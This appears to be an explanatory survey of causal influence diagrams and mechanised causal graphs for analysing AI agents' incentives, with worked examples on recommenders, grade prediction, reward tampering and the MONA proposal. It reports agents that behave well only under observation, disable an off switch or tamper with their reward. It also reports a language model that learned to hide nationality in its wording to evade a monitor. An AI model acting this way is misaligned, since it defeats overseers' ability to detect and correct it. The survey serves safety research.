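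One of their 2021 experiments used a small artificial environment in which an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the other task 10% of the time. In the simulated task, the agent earns a reward of 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in it. In the real task, it earns 2 and 3, respectively. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If so, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3.

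In all 100 training runs, each algorithm arrived at the policy shown here. The average rewards follow from the rules above:

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

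Q-learning and virtual Sarsa behaved as if the supervisor didn't exist, and the supervisor kept catching them. Empirical Sarsa took account of future overrides but not of an override to its current action, so it avoided the real task instead of behaving well in it. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. A policy that chose the real task and always completed its tasks would have averaged 1.8. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

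Whether ignoring overrides is safe depends on the environment. In another small environment, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. In a third environment, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later actions would then be random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it.

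The overrides were in place throughout training, so all four algorithms had a chance to adapt, but two did not. Knowing that an intervention is pre-policy is therefore not enough to predict its effect. Hammond and colleagues' framework also requires an assumption about how each agent chooses its policy, and maximizing expected utility is only one possibility.

The designer can also influence the result by choosing which action to record. If Q-learning receives the action the agent chose before the whisky interfered, it treats the interference as part of the environment and learns to avoid drinking. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state. It would not work in the first experiment, where the supervisor checks what the policy would do in a different state.

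### A policy drawn as an ordinary decision

Langlois and Everitt draw the policy as a decision node, with an arrow into it from a node for the override rule. They explain that the algorithm need not observe the rule directly. It can learn from examples of what happened, and the policy it produces will still depend on the rule. An arrow into a decision normally shows what the decision-maker observes, so a reader might conclude from the diagram alone that the agent can see the override when it acts.

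For example, suppose that the delivery robot described earlier can take the path for a reward of 1 or the shortcut across the flower bed for a reward of 3. On half of all days, a supervisor watches and stops the robot if it takes the shortcut, which makes its reward −3 instead of 3. If the robot can't detect the supervisor, the shortcut's average reward is 0, so training leads the robot to take the path. If the supervisor watches on only one day in ten, the shortcut averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, and training leads the robot to take the shortcut every day. The policy depends on how often the supervisor watches, even though the robot can't detect whether anyone is watching on a given day.

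A robot that can see the supervisor will take the path when watched and the shortcut otherwise. If the supervisor watches on half of all days, the robot averages 2. A safety analysis needs to distinguish this robot from one that can't see the supervisor, because only the robot that can see the supervisor can behave well only when watched.

Kenton and colleagues redrew the diagram to make this clear. In their version, the agent's decision depends on the state it observes, and a separate chance node represents the action after any override. No information link runs from the override to the decision. They use other nodes to represent the rules themselves, and an arrow between these nodes shows that the policy depends on the override rule.

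The original diagrams can also be misread because Langlois and Everitt use them to represent the problem that an algorithm in effect solves, which they say may differ from the process that generates its data. Their diagram for Q-learning therefore shows the agent's actions taking place without modification, and correctly admits no incentive to evade the supervisor. A reader who took it as a diagram of the environment would wrongly conclude that there were no overrides.

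## Drawing the mechanisms explicitly

The rule nodes in that redrawn diagram are mechanism variables. Each one determines how an ordinary, or object-level, variable depends on its parents. The mouse's policy and its probability of slipping are both mechanism variables. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism variable for every node in a diagram, and arrows between mechanisms that depend on each other. Kenton and colleagues adapted it from a construction by Hammond and colleagues, and use it to distinguish the two recommenders that share a diagram.

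### Three kinds of arrow

The mechanism of a variable X is written X̃. The graph contains three kinds of arrow:

- **Object-level edges** join ordinary variables, as in the original diagram.
- **Functional edges** run from each mechanism to its own variable, such as X̃ → X. Every object-level variable has exactly one.
- **Mechanism edges** join mechanisms. If X is the mouse's position and D its choice, X̃ → D̃ means that making the floor more or less slippery can change the mouse's policy.

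No arrow may run from an object-level variable to a mechanism, so nothing that happens in a round can change the rules of that round.

The difference between pre-policy and post-policy interventions now shows in the graph. Somebody who pushes the mouse to the left once has set D and left D̃, the mouse's habit, as it was. This is a post-policy intervention. A pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism, and its effects can travel along mechanism edges to the policy. To measure a mechanism, one watches many rounds after the learning has settled down. (For complete precision, Kenton and colleagues note, one would need infinitely many.)

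Mechanism edges can form a cycle, but object-level edges can't, because no event in a round can be among its own causes. Suppose two drivers meet every morning on a narrow road, and each has a rule of keeping left or keeping right. The best rule for each depends on the other's, so arrows run in both directions between their policies. This cycle means only that each rule must be the best one given the other. Both drivers can keep left or both can keep right, and these are the game's two equilibria.

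Some cycles have no solution. If one driver wants to be on the same side as the other, the other wants to be on the opposite side, and neither may choose at random, no pair of rules satisfies both. Kenton and colleagues' formal definitions assume exactly one solution. Hammond and colleagues instead allow a set of acceptable policies for each decision, so their version can represent games with several equilibria or none.

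### The mouse's graph, arrow by arrow

The mouse's diagram is D → X → U, where U is whether the mouse gets the cheese. The mechanism D̃ is the mouse's policy, and X̃ is the probability p that the mouse ends up where it meant to go. The cheese's location has no node of its own, so it is part of how U depends on X. Ũ is therefore the probability q that the cheese is on the right.

The three functional edges are automatic. That leaves six possible mechanism edges, and the way to test each one is to change one mechanism, hold another fixed and watch the third:

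| Change | Held fixed | Result | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| p from 0.75 to 0.25 | q = 0.9 | The policy switches from right to left | X̃ → D̃ |
| q from 0.9 to 0.1 | p = 0.75 | The policy switches from right to left | Ũ → D̃ |
| Policy from right to left | q | The ice stays the same | none |
| Policy from right to left | p | The cheese stays where it was | none |
| p | Policy | The cheese stays where it was | none |
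| q | Policy | The ice stays the same | none |

The finished graph has seven arrows: two object-level, three functional and two between mechanisms. The experimenter must try enough values to find them. For example, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.6 would not have changed the policy, because going right would still have been best.

The mechanism edges point in the opposite direction to the object-level ones. The mouse's choice affects its position and its chance of cheese, while the mechanisms of position and cheese affect its policy. Kenton and colleagues connect this to an earlier description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future. The mouse has learned from earlier rounds what tends to follow each choice, so nothing travels backwards in time.

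### What an agent values for its own sake

The mouse adapts to changes in the ice and in the cheese, but its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues mark this difference by calling some mechanism edges terminal. An edge W̃ → Ṽ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W's children no longer depend on W.
2. Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V's children no longer depend on V.

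The first condition tests whether W matters apart from its effects, and the second tests whether V adapts for the sake of its consequences. The experimenter cuts a child off from its parents by changing the child's mechanism in a way that any agent present can learn about.

We can test X̃ → D̃ by setting q to 0.5. The mouse then has a one-half chance of cheese wherever it stands, so it has no reason to change its policy when the ice changes. The edge therefore fails the first condition and is not terminal.

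The edge Ũ → D̃ meets the first condition because U has no children. It meets the second because, when p is 0.5, the mouse lands in a random square whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. The edge is therefore terminal.

The same test applies to the first recommender design, which maximised actual clicks. The engineers would make clicks random, regardless of what users saw or believed, and retrain the system. If its choice of posts still depended on how posts change opinions, the edge from that mechanism to the policy would be terminal, and opinions would be among the things the system optimises. If the dependence vanished, the system would have been steering opinions only to get clicks.

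### From experiments to a labelled diagram

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm constructs the mechanised graph from experiments on all the variables, mechanisms included:

1. Pick two variables, W and V, and fix all the others.
2. Change W. If the distribution of V changes for any setting of the others, draw an arrow from W to V.
3. Repeat for every pair, in both directions.
4. Sort the arrows into the three kinds. If an arrow runs from an object-level variable to a mechanism, or a variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism among its parents, report an error.
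5. Test each mechanism edge to see whether it is terminal.

The algorithm holds everything else fixed when it tests for an arrow, so it draws arrows only for direct influence. The mouse's choice (D) affects its chance of getting cheese (U) only through its position, so the algorithm draws no arrow from D to U. In the actor-critic robot, cutting the reward for the shortcut changes the actor's route only through the critic's predictions. The graph therefore has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the critic's policy and another from the critic's policy to the actor's, but none directly from the reward's mechanism to the actor's policy.

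The second algorithm turns this graph into an ordinary influence diagram. It labels a variable as a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, as a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism, and as chance otherwise. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, then discards the mechanisms. For the mouse, D becomes a decision, U a utility and X a chance node. In the actor-critic system, one terminal edge connects the actor's choice with the predicted reward, and another connects the critic's predictions with their accuracy. No terminal edge connects these two pairs, so the algorithm identifies two agents. A system with no mechanism edges has no agents, and its diagram is an ordinary causal graph.

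### What the labels assume

If a mechanised model describes the system and the experimenters can make the required interventions, the first algorithm finds the correct graph. The labels require five further assumptions:

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, and paths from its decisions to its utilities connect them all into one group. No two agents' groups overlap, so they can't share a utility.
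2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent adopts a policy that is best in every situation, given the other agents' policies. This includes situations that never arise.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

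Kenton and colleagues' first theorem is that if a system meets all five, the two algorithms together recover its true diagram, including the arrows, labels and agents.

The tie-breaking assumption matters even for the mouse. When q is 0.5, left and right are equally good, and a mouse that switched between them for no reason would seem to be responding to the ice. Some trained systems violate the second assumption. For example, Q-learning ignored its supervisor's overrides in the experiments described earlier, so changing the override rule would not have revealed the arrow that an optimal policy would produce. The fifth assumption is easy to meet in a simulation, but nobody can make real users' opinions an arbitrary function of the posts they read.

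A system that breaks the first assumption can have a correct mechanised graph and still get the wrong labels. The assistance game was one such case, and Kenton and colleagues describe another in which two agents each affect only the other's utility. For example, the delivery robot's supervisor might no longer stop it, but reduce its reward to −3 if it took the shortcut while somebody was watching. The robot can't tell when somebody is watching. Watching affects only the robot's reward, and the robot's route determines what happens to the supervisor's flower bed.

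As before, watching on half of all days is enough to make the robot learn to take the path. The supervisor's policy therefore protects the flower bed by changing the robot's policy. But watching makes no difference to the flower bed when the robot's policy is held fixed, so the experiments find no terminal edge there, and the second algorithm labels both the supervisor's choice and the flower bed as chance nodes.

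Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence. This raises the decision-theory question of how an agent's own decision should affect its beliefs about the outcome. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory differ on this question, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use mechanised models to distinguish them in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

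The second algorithm can still find a decision when some of the assumptions fail, if the model includes the decision's utility or a variable on the way to it, and this variable matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenters must also be able to make a change that alters the agent's best policy, in a way that lets the agent respond. But under these weaker conditions, the algorithm may also mislabel some variables as decisions.

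### From a diagram back to its mechanisms

The third algorithm starts with a diagram and adds the mechanisms, without any experiments. It uses a test by Koller and Milch called s-reachability. To find out whether the mechanism of V matters to a decision, give V an imaginary extra parent. Then check whether information can pass from that parent to a utility downstream of the decision, for someone who knows the decision and everything observed when making it. If it can, draw an arrow from V's mechanism to the policy. The arrow is terminal if V is itself one of the agent's utilities, and a path leads to it from the decision without passing through another of them. (The pseudocode doesn't repeat that V must be a utility. Read literally, it would also mark the mouse's X̃ → D̃ as terminal.)

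For the heating controller, the algorithm gives these results:

| Mechanism | Arrow to the heating policy |
|---|---|
| How comfort depends on the evening temperature | yes, terminal |
| How the evening temperature depends on the heating and the morning temperature | yes |
| How often mornings are cold | yes |
| How often the thermometer is wrong | yes |
| How power use depends on the heating | no |

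The arrow from the frequency of cold mornings is there because the controller can't observe the morning temperature directly, and this frequency determines how much to trust the thermometer. Suppose that 5% of mornings are cold and the thermometer is wrong one time in ten. It will then show "cold" on 14% of mornings (4.5% that are cold and 9.5% that are mild). A "cold" reading is therefore correct about 32% of the time, and the best policy is to leave the heating off.

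Kenton and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if a diagram meets the five assumptions, adding its mechanisms with the third algorithm and then removing them with the second returns the original diagram.

Which mechanism edges belong in the graph depends partly on how we assume agents choose. In Hammond and colleagues' hiring example, workers know whether they are hard-working before they decide about university. If a worker's policy must be best in every situation, the share of hard-working people in the population is irrelevant to it, so there is no edge from that share to the policy. If the policy only has to maximise average utility, the edge is needed because the share can affect which policies count as best. For example, when everyone is hard-working, a policy's instructions for lazy workers never apply, so more policies count as best because those instructions can be anything.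 Two analysts who agree on every fact about the game could therefore draw different mechanism edges.

### The arrow that the ordinary diagram loses

Going from a mechanised graph to a diagram and back is less reliable, because there are more mechanised graphs than diagrams. Three variables have six possible mechanism edges, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, but there are at most 3³ = 27 ways to label the variables as chance, decision or utility. Some mechanised graphs must therefore share a diagram.

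The third theorem gives two conditions under which discarding a mechanised graph's mechanisms and then reconstructing them with the third algorithm returns the original graph. The graph must come from a system that meets the five assumptions, and every mechanism with an incoming mechanism edge must also have an incoming terminal edge. The second condition means that only decisions may have mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms.

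The recommender with the fitted predictor doesn't meet this condition. Its diagram has nodes for original and influenced opinions (H1 and H2), the user model (M), the posts (D) and predicted clicks (U). Whichever way the engineers obtained the predictor, the mechanised graph has the same six object-level edges and five functional edges. The mechanism edges are:

| Mechanism edge | Prediction with opinion held fixed | Prediction fitted to past clicks |
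|---|---|---|
| Ũ → D̃ | yes, terminal | yes, terminal |
| H̃2 → Ũ | no | yes, not terminal |
| H̃2 → D̃ | no | no |

Both include Ũ → D̃ because the system chooses posts to maximise predicted clicks, so a new prediction rule can lead to a new policy. The dispute is about H̃2 → Ũ, where H̃2 is the way posts change opinions. In the earlier example, only the fitted prediction rule depended on H̃2.

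The bottom row of the table is "no" in both columns because H̃2 affects the fitted system's policy only through the prediction rule. When that rule can change, there is a directed path H̃2 → Ũ → D̃, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence on the user.

The disputed edge passes the first test for being terminal because H2 has no children. It fails the second because U has no children either, so there is nothing to cut and the prediction rule still responds to H̃2. The rule changes because engineers fitted it to data, not because of any downstream effect. The second algorithm therefore keeps the same labels for H2 and U and produces the 2021 diagram from both graphs. Converting that diagram back gives only the graph without H̃2 → Ũ.

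A fitted predictor probably needs further arrows. For instance, if the user model began to describe many moderate users as extreme, refitting would change the predicted clicks for users with that description, so the diagram needs an arrow M̃ → Ũ. The edge H̃2 → Ũ summarises several steps. Posts influence opinions, opinions influence past clicks, a log records those clicks, and the prediction rule is fitted to the log. The diagram has no node for past clicks, so an analyst would have to know about the log to think of testing for this edge.

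The two buildings with the same heating diagram differ in a similar way. In the first, no mechanism edge points to the comfort rule. In the second, the supplier refits the rule to complaints, so an edge runs from the heating policy to the comfort rule's mechanism. If the controller adapts to the new rule, another edge runs in the opposite direction, and the two form a cycle even though there is only one controller.

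Not every mechanised graph can represent these differences. In Hammond and colleagues' version, mechanism edges may point only to policies, and the other mechanisms are fixed parameters that every agent knows. Predicted clicks isn't a decision, so this version doesn't allow the edge H̃2 → Ũ. An analyst using it would have to model the system differently, for example by adding a node for actual clicks and treating the predictor as a second agent whose utility is its accuracy, much like the critic in the actor-critic system.

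### Independent mechanisms

Dawid drew a parameter for every variable in 2002, before this work on agents. In his parameter graph, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, each variable has another variable that sets its distribution. Dawid acknowledged that these parameters might be linked, but did not explore the links. Without those links, a parameter graph corresponds to what Mishra and colleagues call the independent mechanised graph, which has functional edges but no mechanism edges.

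The regime nodes in Dawid's later graphs can only set a variable or leave it alone, whereas a mechanism variable can also change how the variable responds to its parents, as when the ice becomes more slippery. A regime node also doesn't depend on anything else. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* uses a similar convention, which places agents outside the causal system. Under that convention, the mouse's policy could not be an intervention variable, because it responds to the ice and the cheese.

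Much of the research on causality in machine learning relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism does not change any other, and knowing one gives no information about any other. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the principle with the relation between altitude and air temperature. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law that makes high places colder is the same everywhere.

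Agents violate both parts. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, which violates the first part. The policy is also evidence about another mechanism, which violates the second. Someone who knows that the mouse usually lands where it intends, and sees that it has settled into going left, can infer that the cheese is usually on the left.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for an agent's policy and for any mechanism that matters to it. Methods that assume independent mechanisms are therefore unreliable on data that agents helped to produce. Kenton and colleagues mention sociological data and data from reinforcement learning systems during training as likely examples.

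A violation isn't proof of an agent, though. The fitted click rule depends on how people react to posts, but by the terminal-edge test it doesn't adapt for the sake of its consequences. The same would go for any component fitted to data from the surrounding system, such as a comfort score based on complaints. An analyst who looks for dependent mechanisms only at the decision nodes will miss these components.

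### Who decides what counts as a mechanism

The method starts from a division of the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, which the algorithms don't provide. Ryan Carey, who led some of the earlier work on incentives, raised this problem in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' announcement of their paper. Applying the definition of an agent to a physical system requires knowing what counts as a policy and which of the things that shape it count as representations of the agent's influence on the world. An action's consequences can't reach back in time to cause it, so whatever shapes the policy must be something earlier that represents those consequences.

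Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on the division, but replied that a repeated game supplies a natural one. The paper's example is a system that repeatedly chooses an option X and receives a reward U. The derivation has three steps:

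1. Draw two rounds, with a mechanism for each variable. The policy in round two depends on the choice and reward in round one, so arrows run from X₁ and U₁ to the second policy, X̃₂.
2. Remove X₁ and U₁. The route from the first reward mechanism through the first reward to the second policy becomes a direct arrow, Ũ₁ → X̃₂.
3. Merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. To observe the merged policy is to observe the second one, and to set it is to set both.

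The result is a single round, X → U, with a mechanism edge Ũ → X̃. That edge arises because the reward from the previous round, which the drawing leaves out, stands in for the action's consequences.

The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so Everitt regards it as reflecting a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He suggested a separate category of "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

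The derivation shows that the division need not be arbitrary, but the analyst must still decide what counts as a round. For the mouse that learns in context, what it learned from earlier trials appears as mechanism edges if a round is one trial, and as information links if a round is the whole context. The derivation also depends on repetition, so it helps less with a system that makes a single decision after reading a description of the situation.

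In the recommender, the user model could be drawn as either an object-level node or a mechanism node. For one user and one choice of posts, the system observes it, so an object-level node is appropriate. If the engineers keep updating it from clicks, it also changes between rounds in response to how people behave, as a mechanism would. An analyst who draws it as an object-level node should therefore specify how long a round lasts and whether the engineers update the user model within that time.

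## Judging which conclusions the diagram supports

The 2021 argument about the recommender has three parts: a diagram, a theorem about diagrams, and an inference from the theorem to how the system will treat people. The theorem still holds in Kenton and colleagues' example, and the error is in the inference, although they concluded that the example casts doubt on graphical incentive analysis in general.

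### What the theorem proves

The theorem states that a graph with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. Everitt and colleagues give a short proof of this direction. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, changing the decision would not change the variable. If no path leads from the variable to the utility, changing the variable would not change the utility. In either case, the decision can't affect utility through the variable.

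This holds for both recommenders. Neither predictor takes influenced opinions as an input, so neither system has an instrumental control incentive on them.

The theorem compares alternatives within one model, where every function except the policy is fixed. To say that a system doesn't adapt to how people can be influenced is to compare two models, one for each way that people might react. The argument from one to the other has four steps:

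1. No directed path leads from influenced opinions to predicted clicks.
2. So the system has no instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions.
3. If posts changed opinions in a different way, and no other function changed, the same policies would be optimal.
4. If posts changed opinions in a different way, the engineers would end up with the same policy.

The graph supports the argument as far as step 3, but step 4 needs the extra premise that no other function would change. This premise is false with the fitted predictor, because the prediction rule depends on s.

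The original design maximises actual clicks. If engineers keep the redesign's fitted predictor up to date, it gives each post's true click rate, so the redesign shows the same post as the original for every value of s. Yet the graphical criterion admits an incentive to control opinions in the original and rules it out in the redesign.

### Whether adapting amounts to trying

The fitted recommender passes Kenton and colleagues' test for goal-directed influence, because it adapts when engineers refit its predictor. Kenton and colleagues motivate the test by comparing agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but it would not have been larger if the pipe had been wider, so it isn't trying to block anything. They argue that only a system that would adapt can be said to be trying to influence something systematically. This argument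 supports only half of the test, because it doesn't show that every system that adapts is trying to influence something.

Farquhar and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, instead follow Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in defining intention through incentives. A system intentionally influences something if it has an incentive to control that thing and does influence it. They like this definition because it doesn't depend on how the system is built. By this standard, the fitted recommender doesn't intend to change anyone's opinions. The definition of an instrumental control incentive excludes side effects by design, even those that every optimal policy would produce.

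Citing Armstrong and Gorman, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system may systematically influence a variable without an incentive to control it, if the variable and the utility carry information about each other. They suggest studying such cases as "incentivized side-effects".

Much of the disagreement disappears if we add the history of the predictor to the diagram. Suppose the recommender scores each post with the current rule and shows the one with the highest score. The rule is then something the system observes, and the larger graph contains this directed path:

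past influenced opinions → past clicks → prediction rule → posts to show

The prediction rule also affects predicted clicks, so observing it is useful, and the graph admits a response incentive on past users' opinions. But there is still no path from today's influenced opinions to today's predicted clicks, so there is no control incentive on today's opinions. Kenton and colleagues are therefore right that the system responds to how people have been influenced, and Everitt and colleagues are right that it gains nothing by influencing the current user. The control incentive returns if the engineers will refit the rule to today's clicks and training also credits the system with later predictions, because a path then runs from today's posts through today's opinions to a later utility.

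A path between mechanisms doesn't prove that a system adapts. In the variant where users click on the neutral post with probability 0.25, the fitted predictor ranks the polarising post higher for every value of s. The policy therefore never changes with s, even though it depends on the prediction rule and the prediction rule depends on s. The system would make users extreme without passing the test for goal-directed influence.

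For a safety team, whether the system adapts matters more than whether "trying" is the right word. If it adapts, the team should expect it to exploit any new way of changing opinions that raises clicks, including ways nobody has thought of. If it doesn't, the team can concentrate on the side effects of the posts the system already shows.

### The condition on mechanisms

The condition Kenton and colleagues propose for relying on graphical incentive analysis is that no arrow enters the mechanism of any variable other than a decision. A diagram takes the functions for its chance and utility nodes as given and leaves only the policy to work out. If those functions don't depend on one another or on the policy, changing one can alter the policy only by making a different policy optimal, and the graph shows which changes could do that. An arrow into the mechanism of a chance or utility node adds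 another way for a change to affect the policy, which the diagram doesn't show. The condition closely resembles the one under which a mechanised graph can be converted to a diagram and back unchanged.

The method can separate two algorithms or training paradigms when the difference between them adds or removes a node or an arrow. It can't separate the two recommenders, because they differ only in how engineers obtained one function. This also corrects an expectation from 2019, when Everitt and colleagues wrote that different algorithms and training paradigms can lead to different diagrams, so the method can identify algorithms with problematic incentives.

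The critic-only diagram of the delivery robot also fails the condition. It labels the action a chance node, so the actor's way of choosing counts as the mechanism of a non-decision. That mechanism adapts to the critic's predictions, so an arrow enters it, which the condition forbids for non-decisions. This is a sign that either the label is wrong or the diagram is missing something. Relabelling the action as a decision solves the problem, because the actor's way of choosing then counts as a policy, and the condition allows arrows into policies.

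Meeting the condition isn't sufficient, though. The relabelled diagram has two agents, and the theorem covers only one. The diagram with the supervisor who watches the flower bed meets the condition, because every arrow between mechanisms enters a policy. But an analyst who applied the criterion to the supervisor would find no incentive to control the robot's route, even though watching protects the flowers by controlling that route. Checking the condition also can't reveal a missing arrow between ordinary variables, or a training process that ignores its supervisor's overrides.

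Nor is the condition always necessary. Suppose the supplier of the heating controller reprograms heaters to use less power in places with many cold mornings. The mechanism of power use now depends on another mechanism, which breaks the condition. But power use isn't part of the controller's objective and affects nothing else in the diagram, so the same heating policy is still best. What an analyst needs depends on the claim:

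- To conclude that there is no instrumental control incentive on a variable, they need correct arrows between the ordinary variables, but no condition on mechanisms.
- To conclude that the policy doesn't adapt to a particular mechanism, they also need to know that no route leads from it to the policy through the mechanism of a non-decision.

Kenton and colleagues think their condition is often reasonable, because researchers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. This is somewhat reassuring for physical processes, but less so for machine learning systems, where the utility is often the output of a trained model.

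They also suggest that mechanised models might extend incentive analysis to dependent mechanisms, but leave this to future work. A later abstraction result from Jørgensen and colleagues can justify applying the ordinary criterion to an actor and its critic as one agent, and later work by MacDermott and colleagues on decision theories is relevant to agents like the supervisor.

Papers also continue to mention the original result without its conditions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists several uses of these models, including proposals for a design that would prevent a recommender from polarising its users' politics, but the list omits how the click predictor must be trained. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) summarises the approach as taking a causal graph as given and deriving the agent's incentives from it. That is accurate, but the recommender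 case shows how much the derived incentives depend on what is taken as given.

### Grade prediction

To check a published analysis for the recommender's problem, one can ask which components somebody fitted to data, what data they used, and whether each component would have come out differently if the world had been different. The 2021 paper's other main example does well on these questions. A university uses a model that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school to decide whom to admit. In a hypothetical cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the quality of their education, which affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

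The criterion allows a response incentive on race, because the high school is a useful observation that depends on race, but rules one out for gender. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest withholding the high school from the model, which removes the response incentive on race as well.

The predictor is the only fitted component here, and it is the decision. If one school's teaching improved, a retrained predictor would predict higher grades for its students, but the condition allows a policy to adapt in this way. The diagram meets the condition as long as the grades continue to come from the university's examiners and accuracy remains a comparison between two numbers.

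Another weak point is the result for gender, which depends on the absence of an arrow from gender to high school. Omitting that arrow would be wrong in a place with many single-sex schools. Changing a student's gender there would also change their school and possibly their predicted grade, so the graph with the arrow added would admit a response incentive on gender even if gender had no effect on ability or teaching.

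Even if the diagram's arrows are correct, the result guarantees only that at least one optimal policy ignores gender. Suppose students from one school are equally likely to get a B or a C, and the university counts only exact matches as accurate. A model that predicts B for the men and C for the women is as accurate as any other, so it is optimal even though it treats applicants differently because of their gender.

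Withholding the high school from the model has a similar limit. Race then has value of information because it is evidence about the missing school. Everitt and colleagues warn that a model may gain access to such an attribute through unanticipated correlations. If the university later gives the model home addresses, and race affects where people live, the response incentive on race returns.

Another problem is that rejected applicants never receive a university grade, so the university can score the model only on the students it admits. Suppose the model's predictions are off by an average of 0.1 grade points for applicants from one school and 0.3 for an equal number from another. If the university admits everyone, the average error is 0.2. If the model predicts very low grades for everyone from the second school, the university rejects them and the average error falls to 0.1. A correct diagram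 of this arrangement needs an arrow from the predicted grade to whether the student counts towards accuracy. Training on a fixed set of old records avoids this incentive to predict low grades, but those records may still leave out people whom an earlier model rejected.

### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019; published in *Synthese* in 2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask when a reinforcement learning system has an instrumental goal to interfere with its own reward. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A cleaning robot does the first if it rewrites the program that scores its work, and the second if it covers the camera lens. The paper describes design principles for preventing each instrumental goal and concludes that combining these principles can prevent both.

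One of the designs, current-RF optimisation, uses a frozen copy of the present reward function to evaluate future states. If the robot rewrote the program, the frozen copy would still score its work, so the robot would gain nothing from the change. In their 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues grouped this design with the recommender's frozen user model, since both hold part of the world at its current value.

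The audit's conclusion therefore depends on where the reward function came from. If an engineer wrote it by hand rather than fitting it to data, freezing it works as intended. But if engineers fitted it to owners' ratings of earlier robots, some of those robots may have swept dirt under the rug and received high ratings from owners who didn't look there. The fitted function would then reward hiding dirt. Freezing it removes any benefit from changing it later, but preserves the errors it already contains from owners' ratings. If owners became easier to fool, a function fitted to their new ratings would reward concealment more, and the next robot would conceal more, even if it had no incentive to tamper.

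A second design bases the reward function on counterfactual behaviour, which Farquhar and colleagues interpret as using the reward function that would have resulted under some other policy. This can exclude the effect of the robot's own concealment, provided the designers choose a policy that doesn't conceal dirt and can estimate what owners would have said about it.

Farquhar and colleagues also point out that work on reward tampering often assumes that the reward function can't directly influence the rest of the world. This is plausible for a program on an isolated computer, but much less so if the "reward function" is a person's judgement, because people act on their judgements. If a robot persuades its owner that the kitchen is already clean, the owner may start cooking there, which changes the state of the kitchen. A path then runs from the robot's action through the owner's beliefs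 to future states and on to utility, even if a frozen function evaluates those states. The diagram for a computer program would therefore give the wrong answer for a person.

### Approval instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also argue from these diagrams in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a more recent safety proposal. It addresses multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through a plan that its designers would reject if they understood it. MONA training rewards each action only for its immediate results and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later.

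Let s be the current state, a the action, r the immediate reward, s′ the next state and v(s′) the sum of rewards expected from then on. The two objectives are:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]
- MONA: choose a to maximise r(s, a) + A(s, a), where A is the overseer's approval

Farquhar and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams for a MONA system and an ordinary one, and use them to prove that a MONA system, when it acts, has a control incentive on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on later states or rewards. An ordinary system has control incentives on those later states and rewards too. They note that the redesigned recommender is a special case of MONA in which the environment's reward is removed and predicted clicks replace approval.

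This means MONA can have the recommender's problem as well. Suppose engineers fit the approval function to records of how past episodes ended, until A(s, a) equals E[v(s′)]. The approval function is then, in effect, the critic of an actor-critic system. The two objectives are the same, so the same policies maximise them. But approval is still a function of the current state and action, so every arrow in MONA's diagram is correct, and the theorem still rules out a control incentive on later states.

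Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on observed consequences of the system's action, and they tested what happens when it does. In one experiment, a language model rewrote each synthetic loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

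With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the wording of its summaries and scored higher than it could have without that information. With MONA, it scored roughly as high as possible without using nationality. The researchers confirmed the difference by changing only the nationality in each application, which greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but left the MONA model's about the same.

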